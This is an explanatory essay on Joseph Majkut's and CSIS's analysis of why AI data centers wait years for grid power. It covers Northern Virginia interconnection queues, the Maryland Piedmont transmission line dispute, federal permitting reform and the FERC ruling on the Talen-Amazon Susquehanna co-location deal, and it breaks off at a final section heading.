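# Joseph Majkut on Grid Connections, Transmission and Permitting for AI Data Centers

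## Why data centers in Northern Virginia wait years for power

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and most other online services, used about 4.7 percent of U.S. electricity in 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect that share to reach 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). Joseph Majkut, who runs the energy and climate program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the power system cannot meet this growing demand as fast as the AI industry wants. He traces much of the delay to slow grid connections, missing transmission lines, permits, and divided authority between the federal government and the states.

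Majkut co-wrote the three 2025 reports on AI and energy listed on CSIS's podcast page *The Energy Cost of AI with Joseph Majkut*. The central one is CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (March 2025), written with Cy McGeady, Barath Harithas and Karl Smith. *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal* (2025), which Majkut wrote alone for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, takes up the same argument as part of a wider energy policy. A review of grid operators followed in 2026.

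OpenAI funded the March 2025 report, according to its closing note. The company needs power for its data centers, and the report recommends faster permits, emergency powers and public money to get electricity to such sites sooner. The claims that rest on the CSIS team's own judgment therefore deserve the most scrutiny, especially the claim that electricity now holds back AI more than chips do. The waiting times and power plant ratings come from a utility and a grid operator, so readers can check them elsewhere. The team also warns that placing data centers beside existing nuclear plants could raise other customers' bills, so it does not side with the industry throughout.

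### How a large load connects to the grid

A large load is a single customer with very high electricity demand. A 2025 federal proposal sets the threshold at 20 megawatts (MW). Majkut estimates that a large data center today draws 100 to 200 MW, and AI companies plan sites of at least 5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,000 MW, by the end of the decade. The Hoover Dam generates about 1 GW.

Before such a customer can draw power, it must go through interconnection, the studies, upgrades and agreements required to connect to the grid. In a January 2025 podcast, CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), Majkut compared the process to looking for somewhere to plug in a guitar amplifier at a party. The customer needs a place to connect, and planners have to work out whether the grid in that area can supply it without causing blackouts or disturbing the system's voltage and frequency.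 Some such check is unavoidable, but Majkut complained that in the United States "it takes way longer than it ought to."

A data center developer in Northern Virginia first requests power from the local utility, usually Dominion Energy. If a cooperative serves the site, it applies to Dominion on the developer's behalf, because Dominion controls the high-voltage lines. Engineers then check whether the grid could carry the new load when demand is highest, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights. If it could, the utility can connect the customer. If a line or transformer would overload, the customer must wait while the utility designs and builds an upgrade, perhaps a substation or a new circuit. The wait can last years because high-voltage upgrades often take 7 to 10 years to plan, approve and build, while a developer can build a very large data center in 18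 to 24 months, according to the Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, a comparison of Virginia and Texas.

Power plants wait in a separate interconnection queue, under different rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has set the terms since 2003, and the studies are done by the grid operator, the regional body that runs the transmission system and the wholesale market. The Works in Progress essay *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the steps. The operator first models the grid at peak demand with the new plant attached and estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer then decides whether to continue at that cost. A second study covers the physical connection and results in a second bill. The utility begins work only after the developer signs an agreement.

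Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the grid connection requests they have filed since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies for projects behind it in the queue, because engineers may have assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. One 242 MW wind project was already running when a restudy raised its owner's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. The median wait for a power plant grew from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. FERC has since pushed grid operators to study projects in clusters, so that one withdrawal is less disruptive, and to ask for more proof that a project is real.

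No comparable federal rulebook has governed large loads. Authority over a data center's power supply is spread across several bodies:

| Body | What it decides | In Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator | Interstate transmission rates, wholesale market rules, terms for connecting power plants | FERC |
| Grid operator | Power plant studies, regional transmission plans, auctions for future capacity | PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia |
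| Utility | Studies and timing for large loads, construction of lines and substations | Dominion Energy, with local cooperatives |
| State utility commission | Retail rates, approval of utility investments | State Corporation Commission |
| County | Zoning and land use | Loudoun, Prince William, Fairfax |

Only the federal government can treat leadership in AI as a national goal, but the Federal Power Act leaves retail rates and utilities' investments in power plants mainly to the states. The CSIS team calls this a "jurisdictional dilemma." It would keep that division of authority but give state officials better options. FERC did not act on large-load connections until June 2026, when it told grid operators to defend or revise their rules.

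### The seven-year wait

Speed-to-power is the time a data center site waits for electricity, and the CSIS team considers it the main factor in deciding where to build. The team's main example is Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, where it reports waits of up to seven years.

The seven-year figure goes back to August 2024. Bloomberg (2024) reported a letter in which Dominion's transmission arm told utilities and cooperatives to expect connections to take one to three years longer. The process had usually taken three to four years (Axios 2024), so the new range was four to seven. The longer wait applied only to sites above 100 MW that Dominion had not already evaluated. Seven years was therefore the upper bound for a large new campus, and many smaller or earlier projects faced shorter waits. Majkut leaves out these limits in both the joint and the sole-authored text.

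Still, the local figures make long waits plausible. Mike Turner, who represents Ashburn on Loudoun County's board, presented them in a personal capacity at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Rural Community Action Assembly* in April 2026. Power demand in the county rose from about 1 GW in 2018 to 5.33 GW in 2025. The lines into Loudoun can carry roughly 9.3 GW, but not all the way to the loop that feeds "Data Center Alley" around Ashburn. Three more lines would raise the total to 15.6 GW in 2028 at the earliest. Turner projects demand of 17.75 GW by 2030, assuming it will multiply by 3.3 in five years, as it did between 2020 and 2025. That may well be too high, but even half the projected increase would push demand past what the present lines can carry.

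Virginia law requires utilities to serve everyone in their territory, so Dominion cannot turn customers away. Turner says utilities "delay but don't deny" service.

The queue has grown since Majkut and colleagues wrote. Dominion held about 40,000 MW of data center requests in December 2024. Citing the company's filing with the state commission, JoJack (2026) reported in *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* that the total had reached about 70,000 MW by February 2026, nearly three times the highest demand the utility has ever recorded. Dominion expects to connect about 25,000 MW of this by the end of 2031, and the other 45,000 MW has no connection date. Around ten new requests arrive each month, totaling 2,000 to 3,000 MW.

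Dominion takes up about ten large projects at a time and caps each at 300 MW, according to States Newsroom's *New state law mandates review of Dominion’s load forecasting* (2026). A batch therefore holds at most about 3,000 MW, roughly what developers request in a busy month. Cody Murphey of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said in April 2026 that the queue can take up to 15 years to cycle through. The coalition is fighting Dominion's rules before the commission, so it has an incentive to quote the worst case. But even by Dominion's own dates, a developer who files in late 2026 will get power some time after 2031 if the utility works through its list in order. The commission has asked Dominion to consider a fast track for some applicants, but as of April the company had not proposed one.

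Developers stay in Northern Virginia despite the wait partly because of its internet connections. The region was an early node of ARPANET, the government network that preceded the internet, and it still has major exchange points and dense fiber. Data centers that answer users' requests in real time benefit from being close to those users. Virginia also exempts data center equipment from sales tax, and counties such as Loudoun and Prince William used to approve large campuses quickly, though Loudoun ended automatic approval in March 2025. Data centers that only train AI models depend much less on location, and their developers have looked for power elsewhere, including in Louisiana and Mississippi. Even so, the CSIS team expected Virginia to remain the country's most important cluster, with 20 GW or more by 2030.

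Higher power prices do little to shorten the queue. Majkut, drawing on earlier joint work, divides the total cost of an AI data center into roughly 80 percent for chips, 15 percent for the building and 5 percent for power. On those shares, doubling the power price would raise the total by about 5 percent, whereas a delay can leave the chips and the building earning nothing. When xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, opened in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site, at a much higher cost per unit of electricity than power from a large grid-connected plant. Majkut links this indifference to price to the current rush for position in AI, and it could fade if the rush does.

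### The claim that the grid has no spare capacity

The CSIS team sees a national problem behind the local queue. When the team wrote, American power plants had a combined maximum output of 1,318 GW, 172 GW more than in 2010, while electricity use had barely changed. But a solar farm produces nothing on a winter night, so planners work with effective capacity, the share of a plant's maximum output that they count on when demand peaks. When a utility replaces 1 GW of coal with 1 GW of solar, total maximum output stays the same but effective capacity drops sharply.

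The team applied PJM's ratings to the whole national fleet and found that effective capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen. The capacity needed to serve a new load is the load divided by the rating. For a 1 GW data center that gives:

| Source | PJM rating | Capacity needed to match 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.05 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
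| Solar | 13% | 7.7 GW |

All of these come before reserves, the margin planners hold against breakdowns and bad forecasts. Gas falls below coal because its fuel supply has failed during winter storms.

American solar plants ran at 23.4 percent of their maximum output on average in 2024, according to Turner's slides. At that rate, 7.7 GW of panels would yield about 1.8 GW averaged over the year, nearly twice what the data center uses. About 4.3 GW would cover its annual consumption. The rest is for a few hours when power is short, and nobody would build that much extra solar when batteries or gas plants can cover those hours. The team expects utilities to combine gas, solar and storage.

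The team concludes that there is "effectively no 'spare capacity'" at the national level, though it says some regions may have some. Each new gigawatt of data center demand would then need a matching gigawatt of effective capacity in the same planning region. The team admits that the method is rough, because each grid operator rates plants differently and PJM's ratings may not suit Arizona. The conclusion is also worded more strongly than the calculation supports. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the existing system has enough plants and lines to take on new demand for most hours of the year. It runs short at peak demand, so a customer that can cut its use during those hours, known as a flexible load, might connect sooner.

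At peak demand, though, events in PJM have supported the team's view. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to being available in a future year. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for 2025–26. In *Power grid auction falls short of meeting 2028-29 energy needs*, Shaw (2026) reported in September 2026 that a later auction had failed to secure enough commitments for 2028–29. The auction's organizers pointed to data centers, and Dominion also blamed the retirement of fossil-fuel plants.

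### Why Texas connects plants faster

Texas adds power plants faster than any other state, and the CSIS team largely credits a rule called connect-and-manage. Elsewhere, a plant usually waits until crews have finished every upgrade the studies require. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the grid operator for most of the state, lets a plant connect earlier, provided it shuts off at peak times when the lines can't carry its output. The owner earns money in the meantime, and customers get cheap power for most of the year.

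The team doubts that others can match this without "significant, slow, and politically challenging market restructuring." The obstacle is that PJM pays plants to commit to being available at peak demand, and a plant that must shut off then can't qualify. Developers across the country can already request this more limited connection, but 87 percent of requests, measured by capacity, are for full service. ERCOT pays only for electricity and related grid services, and lets wholesale prices rise as high as $5,000 per megawatt-hour when supply is short. To copy Texas fully, PJM would have to end its capacity payments, accept similar price spikes, and persuade 13 states. Works in Progress suggests letting plants connect early on limited terms and apply for full service later, a smaller step that looks more practical.

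Texas has a queue of data centers despite the rule. The rule helps power plants connect faster, but a plant that shuts off at peak demand adds nothing when power is scarcest. ERCOT was tracking 226 GW of large-load requests in December 2025, up from 63 GW a year earlier, on a grid whose record demand is about 86 GW. On August 3, 2026, the governor ordered a pause on data center development until officials had audited every project in the process.

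### Too few plants, or too few connections

In the January 2025 podcast, Majkut said "we have plenty of energy to meet the load growth numbers" if you count the power plants waiting to connect to the grid. But he said many of those plants would never be connected.

The two claims are compatible because one is about existing plants and the other is about proposed ones. The projects in a queue could also generate plenty of energy over a year but supply much less power at peak demand, such as on a winter evening, than the queue's size suggests. In January 2025 the Texas queue held 153 GW of solar. At PJM's rating, which is only a stand-in for Texas conditions, that is about 20 GW of effective capacity, and developers will abandon many of the projects. The queue's 165 GW of storage would add to the effective capacity.

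Works in Progress blames the wait entirely on grid connection. It argues that America has the electricity, but that the first-come, first-served queue costs almost nothing to enter and so fills up with speculative projects. Its remedy is to auction fast-track places to the developers who value them most. The essay reports that if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck for years in PJM's queue had connected, the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63 percent less. That is good evidence that slow connection helped cause the shortage, but it doesn't show that there is no shortage now. The same essay reports that PJM could not buy enough future capacity in 2025. Faster paperwork would not produce gas turbines either. When the CSIS team wrote, manufacturers' order books already ran past 2028, so a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030.

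Neither account quite fits Northern Virginia. The seven-year estimate came from Dominion's transmission business and measures how long the utility needs to reinforce its network. The CSIS team cites it as proof that electricity supply is the constraint and then focuses mostly on power plants, but a new plant in Ohio can't supply Ashburn if the lines between them are full. Some of the requests in the queue may not reflect real demand. Google's representative told the Virginia commission that Dominion lacks strong tools to weed out speculative or duplicate requests, and better screening could move serious projects forward without waiting for new construction. To meet the remaining demand, the region needs either nearby plants or more transmission lines. The team recommends faster permits for local generation, including offshore wind, and emergency federal authority to finish the lines that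 would bring in power from neighboring states.

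## Transmission lines and permits: the Piedmont Reliability Project

The CSIS team singled out the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project for federal help. The 67-mile, 500-kilovolt line would run through rural Maryland from northern Baltimore County, across Carroll County, to the Doubs substation in southern Frederick County, a few miles from the Potomac River and Loudoun County, Virginia. Data centers in Northern Virginia will probably use the power, according to WFMD's *Maryland PSC Develops Procedural Schedule For Md. Piedmont Reliability Project* (2025). PJM approved the line and, as The Banner reported, commissioned the New Jersey company PSEG to build it.

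### Maryland's review

PSEG cannot build the line without a certificate from the Maryland Public Service Commission. It asked for a decision by the end of March 2026 so that it could finish the line by June 1, 2027. The commission instead planned a review lasting into February 2027, but in April 2026 the state's Power Plant Research Program called that schedule untenable because the program still lacked complete data on the project. Under the commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026), issued in August, evidentiary hearings will run from May 11 to 21, 2027, and the commission aims to rule within 60 days. A PSEG spokesman said in WCBM's *PSEG plans to push back Maryland Piedmont power line completion until 2028* that construction would take another 15 to 18 months. If Maryland approves the line on time, it should open between October 2028 and January 2029.

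PJM had warned of "system collapse and blackouts" as soon as June 2027. The commission replied that it was confident PJM could keep the grid running during the review. In June 2026, PJM told the commission that Maryland still needed the line for its own reliability. PJM chose the project and has reason to defend it, but it knows the regional grid better than any other party to the case. The line can't be ready for the summer of 2027 or 2028, so both summers will test PJM's warning of blackouts.

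According to Conduit Street's *PSC Sets 2027 Timeline for Controversial Transmission Line Project* (2025), the three counties on the route object that the line would damage farmland, preserved open space and historic sites. They also object to the possible use of eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use in return for payment. Farm bureaus, river conservation groups and a residents' group called Stop MPRP have joined the case before the commission.

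Many landowners also refused to let surveyors onto their land. PSEG sued hundreds of them, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered them to allow the surveys. On August 6, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that order against 117 parties (Condon, 2026, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules*). The court reasoned that PSEG would have "no viable path" to a certificate without access to the land. The lower-court judge has since held one resident in contempt and let U.S. marshals accompany surveyors onto a few properties. In November the landowners asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Willis, 2026, *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court to hear*). The dispute so far covers only surveys, and PSEG does not yet have the right to build the line or acquire land for it.

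### Why the CSIS team chose this line

In March 2025 CSIS recommended that the federal government "authorize and partially fund" the Piedmont project. Planning was complete and PJM had approved the line, but state politics was still an obstacle. CSIS counted it among several PJM projects that state siting and permitting rules were holding up. The line would also add capacity between Northern Virginia and the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner plans to restart an 835 MW reactor in 2028 under a deal with Microsoft. It would improve access to other power plants in Pennsylvania and the Midwest.

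Maryland has not refused the line, however, and state politics explains only part of the delay. The state's reviewers lacked data, and the surveys that landowners resisted cover forests, wildlife and other natural features. A federal agency would need much the same information before approving a route, so moving the case to Washington would probably save less time than the gap between June 2027 and late 2028.

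### Who gains from a line and who pays for it

Majkut makes the economic case for federal involvement in his Aspen paper. High-voltage lines between states often last 80 years or more, and their benefits spread across a region. No single state has enough reason to pay for benefits that go to its neighbors or future customers. States therefore fund lower-value local projects and neglect the regional lines that would do more to stabilize the grid and lower costs.

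Suppose, for example, that a line costs $1 billion and is worth $600 million to each of three states. Together the states would gain a net $800 million, but any state that paid for the line alone would lose $400 million. Each state would therefore prefer a local project that costs $1 billion and returns $1.1 billion, even though its net gain of $100 million is only an eighth of the line's.

The argument works best for lines between grid regions, where no single operator plans the system or allocates its cost. Within its own region, PJM already chooses the lines and spreads their cost, and Maryland's ratepayer advocate has challenged that allocation before FERC. Piedmont already has a builder and a source of revenue. Sharing its cost more widely would not remove the objection that Maryland is being asked to accept towers on its farmland for a line that partly benefits Virginia.

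A Pennsylvania case shows the conflict between states more directly. PJM selected a line called Project 9A to relieve congestion that had raised wholesale prices in Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia. The line would probably raise prices in Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Federal appeals court leans toward transmission developer*, and that state's regulators rejected it. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the region ruled that federal law overrode the rejection, according to *Third Circuit Upholds FERC Jurisdiction Over Regional Transmission Planning in PJM Dispute* (Phillips, Gulstone and colleagues, 2025). Pennsylvania's attorney general wanted to appeal, arguing in *Sunday v. Transource* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2026) that the ruling upset "the delicate state-federal balance of power over land use." The Supreme Court denied his request to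 enter the case.

That decision came six months after the CSIS report and weakens the case for new legislation. Maryland is in a different appeals circuit, so the ruling does not bind courts there. But if Maryland rejected Piedmont because it disagreed with PJM about the need for the line, PSEG would have a strong precedent to cite. The ruling would help PSEG less if Maryland reviewed the project slowly or rejected it because of the route's effects on land.

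### How the proposed fixes would work

The CSIS team's quickest option relies on the energy emergency that President Trump declared in 2025. Agencies would fast-track permits for power plants, gas infrastructure and transmission, with Northern Virginia as the priority. The team also wants emergency powers to cover siting approval for lines in late-stage development. Speeding up federal permits is fairly simple, but Piedmont still needs a state certificate, and the report names no law that would let a president replace one. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) describes how Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for the grid in April 2026. In one of his two findings, he called the constrained grid a growing threat to national defense. The section he used supports federal purchases and financing but gives no power over a line's route.

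A more lasting option builds on national interest corridors. Under a 2005 law, the Department of Energy can designate an area where the country needs more transmission, and FERC can then use its "backstop siting authority" to approve a line there if the state refuses or fails to act. The CSIS team would extend the corridors to gas pipelines and give the energy secretary wide discretion to pick projects of strategic value. Those projects would get fast-tracked permits and access to federal grants, loans or purchase contracts. The team reasons that the country should help pay when Washington overrides a state for the national benefit. This would protect ratepayers but do little for farmers with towers in their fields.

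In the Aspen paper, Majkut goes further and proposes a federal power to site transmission lines, like the one FERC has over interstate gas pipelines. A pipeline company can apply to FERC for a certificate without first being rejected by a state commission, and approval lets it use eminent domain along the route. Majkut expects a single federal agency to be faster, to prevent conflicts between state and federal officials, and to make it harder for interest groups to block a line by lobbying one state. That last effect is a benefit only if the groups are wrong about the line. Under the pipeline model, states have still been able to block projects by withholding permits under the Clean Water Act.

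The grants would come from a $10.5 billion grid fund that Congress created in 2021. The Department of Energy had awarded $7.6 billion of it to 105 projects, including smart grids and storm repairs. The CSIS team wants the rest to go only to high-voltage equipment that helps data centers connect quickly, so that other customers pay less of the cost. It puts the remainder at $2.4 billion, though its own figures leave $2.9 billion. It considers either amount far too small and asks Congress for more.

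"Anchor tenant" contracts address a different obstacle. A merchant developer, which sells capacity on a line, struggles to borrow until it has customers, and customers hesitate to commit to a line that may never be built. Under the same 2021 law, the Department of Energy can buy some of the capacity early. The developer uses that contract to raise private money, other customers sign up, and the government sells or auctions its share. Taxpayers bear the risk that too few buyers appear.

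Anchor tenancy might help a project like the 420-mile North Plains Connector between North Dakota and Montana. Its developers have nonbinding deals with ten utilities, and a firm federal contract would give lenders more to rely on. Anchor tenancy would do little for Piedmont, because the developer of a line that PJM commissions recovers the cost through regulated charges.

### Building on federal land

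Developers who build on federal land can avoid some state and local permits. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find and prepare sites for data centers. The order required clean power that was newly built, matched to the data center's use hour by hour, and deliverable to the site. Majkut forecast that the order would not stay in force as written. Two months later, the CSIS team recommended dropping the clean-power conditions so that gas plants could supply the sites. The team also recommended using the land mainly for nuclear, geothermal and solar generation.

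As forecast, Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that kept the federal sites but dropped the clean-power conditions. Few developers have chosen federal land, however. The climate news site Heatmap counts more than 2,800 data center projects under way in the United States, with fewer than 1 percent planned for federal land. Conservation groups have found only 17 applications for Bureau of Land Management land. One reason is cost. A 2026 review by the research organization RAND, which Heatmap cites, found that the energy and construction infrastructure at many federal sites could cost as much as the data center itself.

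Projects on federal land can still cause local conflict. After officials in Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center in 2026, the bureau tried to let the developer use a federal parcel next to the town. In McCracken County, Kentucky, officials supported a project on federal land but lost the leverage to negotiate strong local benefits. Any new transmission line to a federal site may also have to cross private land.

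### The argument over state authority

The CSIS team promises to avoid "radically altering" state authority over retail rates and utilities' investments in power plants, but it would let a federal official overrule a state commission on siting. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because siting is a separate power, but the report's wording makes the change sound smaller than it is. An override would also take away one of state officials' options, which the team wants to expand.

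S&P Global's *US energy subcommittee hears mixed views on FERC grid permitting authority* (2026) reports that former regulators and grid experts disagreed about this power at a House subcommittee hearing on May 13, 2026. Tony Clark, a former FERC commissioner who now runs the national association of state utility regulators, said states approve the "vast majority" of projects. He said they usually reject lines that rely too heavily on eminent domain or compare poorly with cheaper alternatives. Mark Christie, a former FERC chairman and Virginia regulator, wanted each project to go through formal fact-finding and doubted that FERC could be "an expert in all 50 states."

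Rob Gramlich, who heads the consulting firm Grid Strategies, defended a federal backstop but criticized the existing one. The Department of Energy had not yet designated any corridors under the current framework. If it did, it would carry out an environmental review of the corridor and FERC would then review the same line again, but Gramlich wanted only one review. He also estimated that clearer federal authority would affect less than 10 percent of proposed projects.

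That estimate fits Clark's claim that states approve most lines, but neither figure is conclusive, because a count of projects gives a short local line the same weight as a 500-kilovolt link between states. Large lines are the most likely to create winners and losers. In another PJM dispute, two of West Virginia's three utility commissioners questioned the need for a different 500-kilovolt line in October 2026, according to News and Sentinel's *PSC questions local property and rate impacts of grid expansion* (2026). Christie wants to protect the fact-finding done in hearings like that one. Such hearings can expose a weak case for a line, but they also let one state stop a project that its neighbors need.

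Witnesses at the House hearing agreed more about planning, and generally supported new federal rules on how neighboring regions plan lines together and split the cost. A 2024 study by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets grid reliability standards, found that the country could prudently add about 35 GW of transfer capacity between regions. Majkut's point about underinvestment is most persuasive for these lines between regions, which need rules on splitting the cost as much as authority over routes.

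### What Congress passed

Congress has since adopted part of this agenda. On December 1, 2026, the House voted 249 to 176 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate had passed in November. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 Democrats supported it and 11 Republicans opposed it. St. John (2026) wrote in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that Trump was likely to sign it that week.

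The act requires grid planners to work across regions and sets a federal framework for permits and cost-sharing. Lala (2026) explains in *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right* that it also directs the Department of Energy to study congestion and lets the department designate areas for public financing. That comes close to the CSIS team's idea of pairing federal authority with federal money. The act also speeds up the federal backstop for transmission lines, but Heatmap notes that it remains weaker than the one for gas pipelines, so Majkut's full proposal did not pass. The act also limits states' use of the Clean Water Act to block pipeline construction.

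Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost-sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). Majkut's economic argument supports that view, since regions that can agree on how to split costs fairly have less reason to avoid shared lines. Much now depends on which of its many new tasks FERC does first.

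Most of the opposition concerned other parts of the act, which narrows federal environmental reviews and shortens the time for lawsuits against projects. House Democratic leaders said it "guts the National Environmental Policy Act." The environmental law group Earthjustice opposed the act as a whole but strongly supported its transmission section.

The act doesn't change local control over data centers. Heatmap's data show that most canceled projects fail because they can't get a local or state permit. In 2026 developers canceled more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion in proposed investment, after strong local opposition. New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, partly to keep residents from paying for lines built for demand that might never arrive. The CSIS team's siting proposals apply to power lines, pipelines and power plants, so they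 would not have overridden any of these decisions. Faster transmission could shorten the wait for a data center that a community has accepted, but it won't overcome local opposition.

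## Data centers beside power plants: the Susquehanna proposal

A developer who can't wait for new lines can try to avoid needing them by building next to a power plant, which is called co-location. The best-known attempt was at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, whose two reactors can produce 2,520 MW. In March 2024 the plant's owner, Talen Energy, announced the sale of a neighboring data center campus to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, with a long-term contract for power from the plant. Amazon planned a 960 MW data center there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*.

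The campus took its power directly from the plant, on the plant's side of the grid connection, an arrangement known as behind-the-meter generation. Because the power never crossed the local utility's lines, Amazon could start using it without waiting for the utility to build more lines.

### What FERC rejected

An existing agreement let the plant send 300 MW to the campus. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC to raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM had found that sending more than that would require upgrades to the surrounding grid, so Amazon could not reach 960 MW until they were built, even though the campus was next to a reactor.

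FERC rejected the request in November 2024 by two votes to one. A grid operator that wants to depart from its standard connection agreement for one plant bears a "high burden" to show that something particular to that plant makes the special terms necessary. PJM argued that Susquehanna was the first case of its kind, but FERC found in its *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) that many of the special terms mirrored PJM's general guidance on co-location and that other companies wanted similar deals. FERC did not decide whether the arrangement was safe or fair to other customers.

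Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. He called the decision a step backward for reliability and national security, and would have approved the deal with regular reports on how it worked. Mark Christie, who voted with the majority, answered that approval would set a precedent for similar deals and that Phillips had not shown any danger from waiting. Nuclear News' *FERC denies Talen-Amazon agreement* (2025) reports that the commission stood by its decision in April 2025. The plant's owner also challenged FERC in a federal appeals court.

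Much of the argument was about money. The utilities Exelon and American Electric Power estimated that the deal could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. They based this on what the local utility, PPL, would charge a 480 MW customer running almost constantly, which works out at about $34 per megawatt-hour. The plant's owner replied that this was revenue PPL would not earn, and that PPL had built nothing for the campus that other customers could end up paying for. PPL also thought the estimate was too high. The $140 million is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone's bill would have risen.

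The utilities had a stronger argument that the campus relied on the grid. When one reactor failed in November 2023, the campus drew grid power for several hours instead of switching to the other reactor as intended. The owner paid for the service and installed equipment to disconnect the campus automatically in future. PJM's independent market monitor still called full isolation at a nuclear plant an "illusion," because the campus would continue to benefit from the grid's reserves and frequency control. Constellation, which owns other reactors, countered that any such services go to the plant and that the data center does not increase their use.

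Talen and Amazon restructured the deal in June 2025. Amazon will buy up to 1,920 MW over 17 years for a total of $18 billion, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*. Talen executives told investors that FERC's rejection had made the change necessary. Under the new terms, the plant supplies the PJM grid, Talen sells the power to Amazon, and PPL delivers it, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. The companies planned to move the existing campus to the same arrangement in spring 2026, after work on the transmission connection. Using PPL's lines resolves most of the complaint about unpaid delivery charges, but Amazon is still contracting for most of the output of a plant that already served the grid.

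### Three arrangements

The joint March 2025 report by Majkut and colleagues separates co-location at existing plants from two arrangements that it treats more favorably:

| Arrangement | Example | Effect on the grid's supply | View in the joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data center with new generation | Meta's 2 GW site in Louisiana, with two gas plants | Supply grows along with demand | No significant policy question |
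| New data center using an existing plant | The original Susquehanna deal | Other customers lose the plant's capacity | Approve case by case, perhaps with conditions |
| Islanding: data center and plants with no grid connection | ExxonMobil's plan for 1.5 GW of gas generation | None directly | Encourage it and clear legal obstacles |

CSIS warns that using an existing plant to power a data center would "look like the sudden retirement of a large amount of generation." If a data center took the whole output of a 1 GW reactor, other customers would lose 0.95 GW of effective capacity by PJM's ratings, and replacing it would take about 1.2 GW of new gas plants.

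Capacity prices would then rise for everyone. PJM's auction accepts the cheapest offers first, and the last offer it needs sets the price for every plant. In a region that needs 100 GW, for example, that offer might be $100 per megawatt per day. If the reactor leaves and its 0.95 GW is replaced at $110, every plant gets $110 and customers pay $365 million more per year. If regulators cap the price instead, the region may have to run with smaller reserves. The market monitor also expected higher energy prices and more emissions, since costlier fossil-fuel plants would run in place of the reactors.

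PJM's proposed terms included a limited duty to replace capacity. If the plant wanted to serve more of the data center's demand partway through a year for which it had already sold its capacity, it first had to buy replacement capacity. It could buy this from another existing plant, so Majkut and colleagues are right that nobody had to build anything.

Their comparison with a retirement leaves out what would happen if Amazon built the same data center elsewhere in PJM and connected it to the grid. Demand would then rise by about as much as supply falls under co-location. The plant owner's economists made this argument to FERC, and it is sound as long as the data center would be built in the region anyway. The main danger specific to co-location is speed. A data center beside a reactor can open in two years, whereas a grid connection that takes seven gives PJM time to find more capacity. Several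 other nuclear plants in PJM could have made similar deals, so the grid might have lost supply in several large steps.

### The proposed compromise

The joint report suggests letting the Department of Energy approve data centers at existing nuclear plants for a limited period, for example through 2030. The department would assess reliability in each case. It could require each deal to include firm plans and money to begin building an equivalent amount of new generation, possibly with federal support. The data center would get power quickly, and the new generation would eventually replace the capacity the region had lost.

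The weak point is the gap between when the data center opens and when the replacement plant starts. Suppose the department approves a 1 GW deal in 2026, the data center opens in 2028, and the replacement gas plant starts in 2031. PJM would be short 0.95 GW for three years, beginning in a period for which its auction has already failed to secure enough capacity. A new large reactor would leave a longer gap, because the CSIS team expects construction to take at least six years. A financial commitment might compensate customers if the project failed, but it would not supply the missing power. The department could reduce the risk by letting the data center use more power only as the replacement comes online, though this would give up much of the speed that makes co-location attractive.

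It would also be hard to prove that the replacement would not have been built anyway. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple (2026) found in *Breaking the speed limit*, an analysis for the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, that utilities in PJM had committed to serve 78 GW of large loads, while the plants in development offered only 36 GW of effective capacity. A data center company could meet the condition on paper by signing a contract with one of those plants, without adding to the region's supply.

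The condition would also not cover deals that go through the grid, including Amazon's restructured contract. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy nearly 3.6 GW from Constellation's reactors in PJM, according to Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026). Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, puts the new capacity at 890 MW, about a quarter of the purchase. Together with an Amazon contract signed around the same time, the deal supports almost 1.1 GW of nuclear expansions. Technology companies are evidently willing to pay for some new capacity without a federal condition, but under a rule requiring full replacement, Google would have had to fund about four times as much new capacity.

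### What FERC ordered in December 2025

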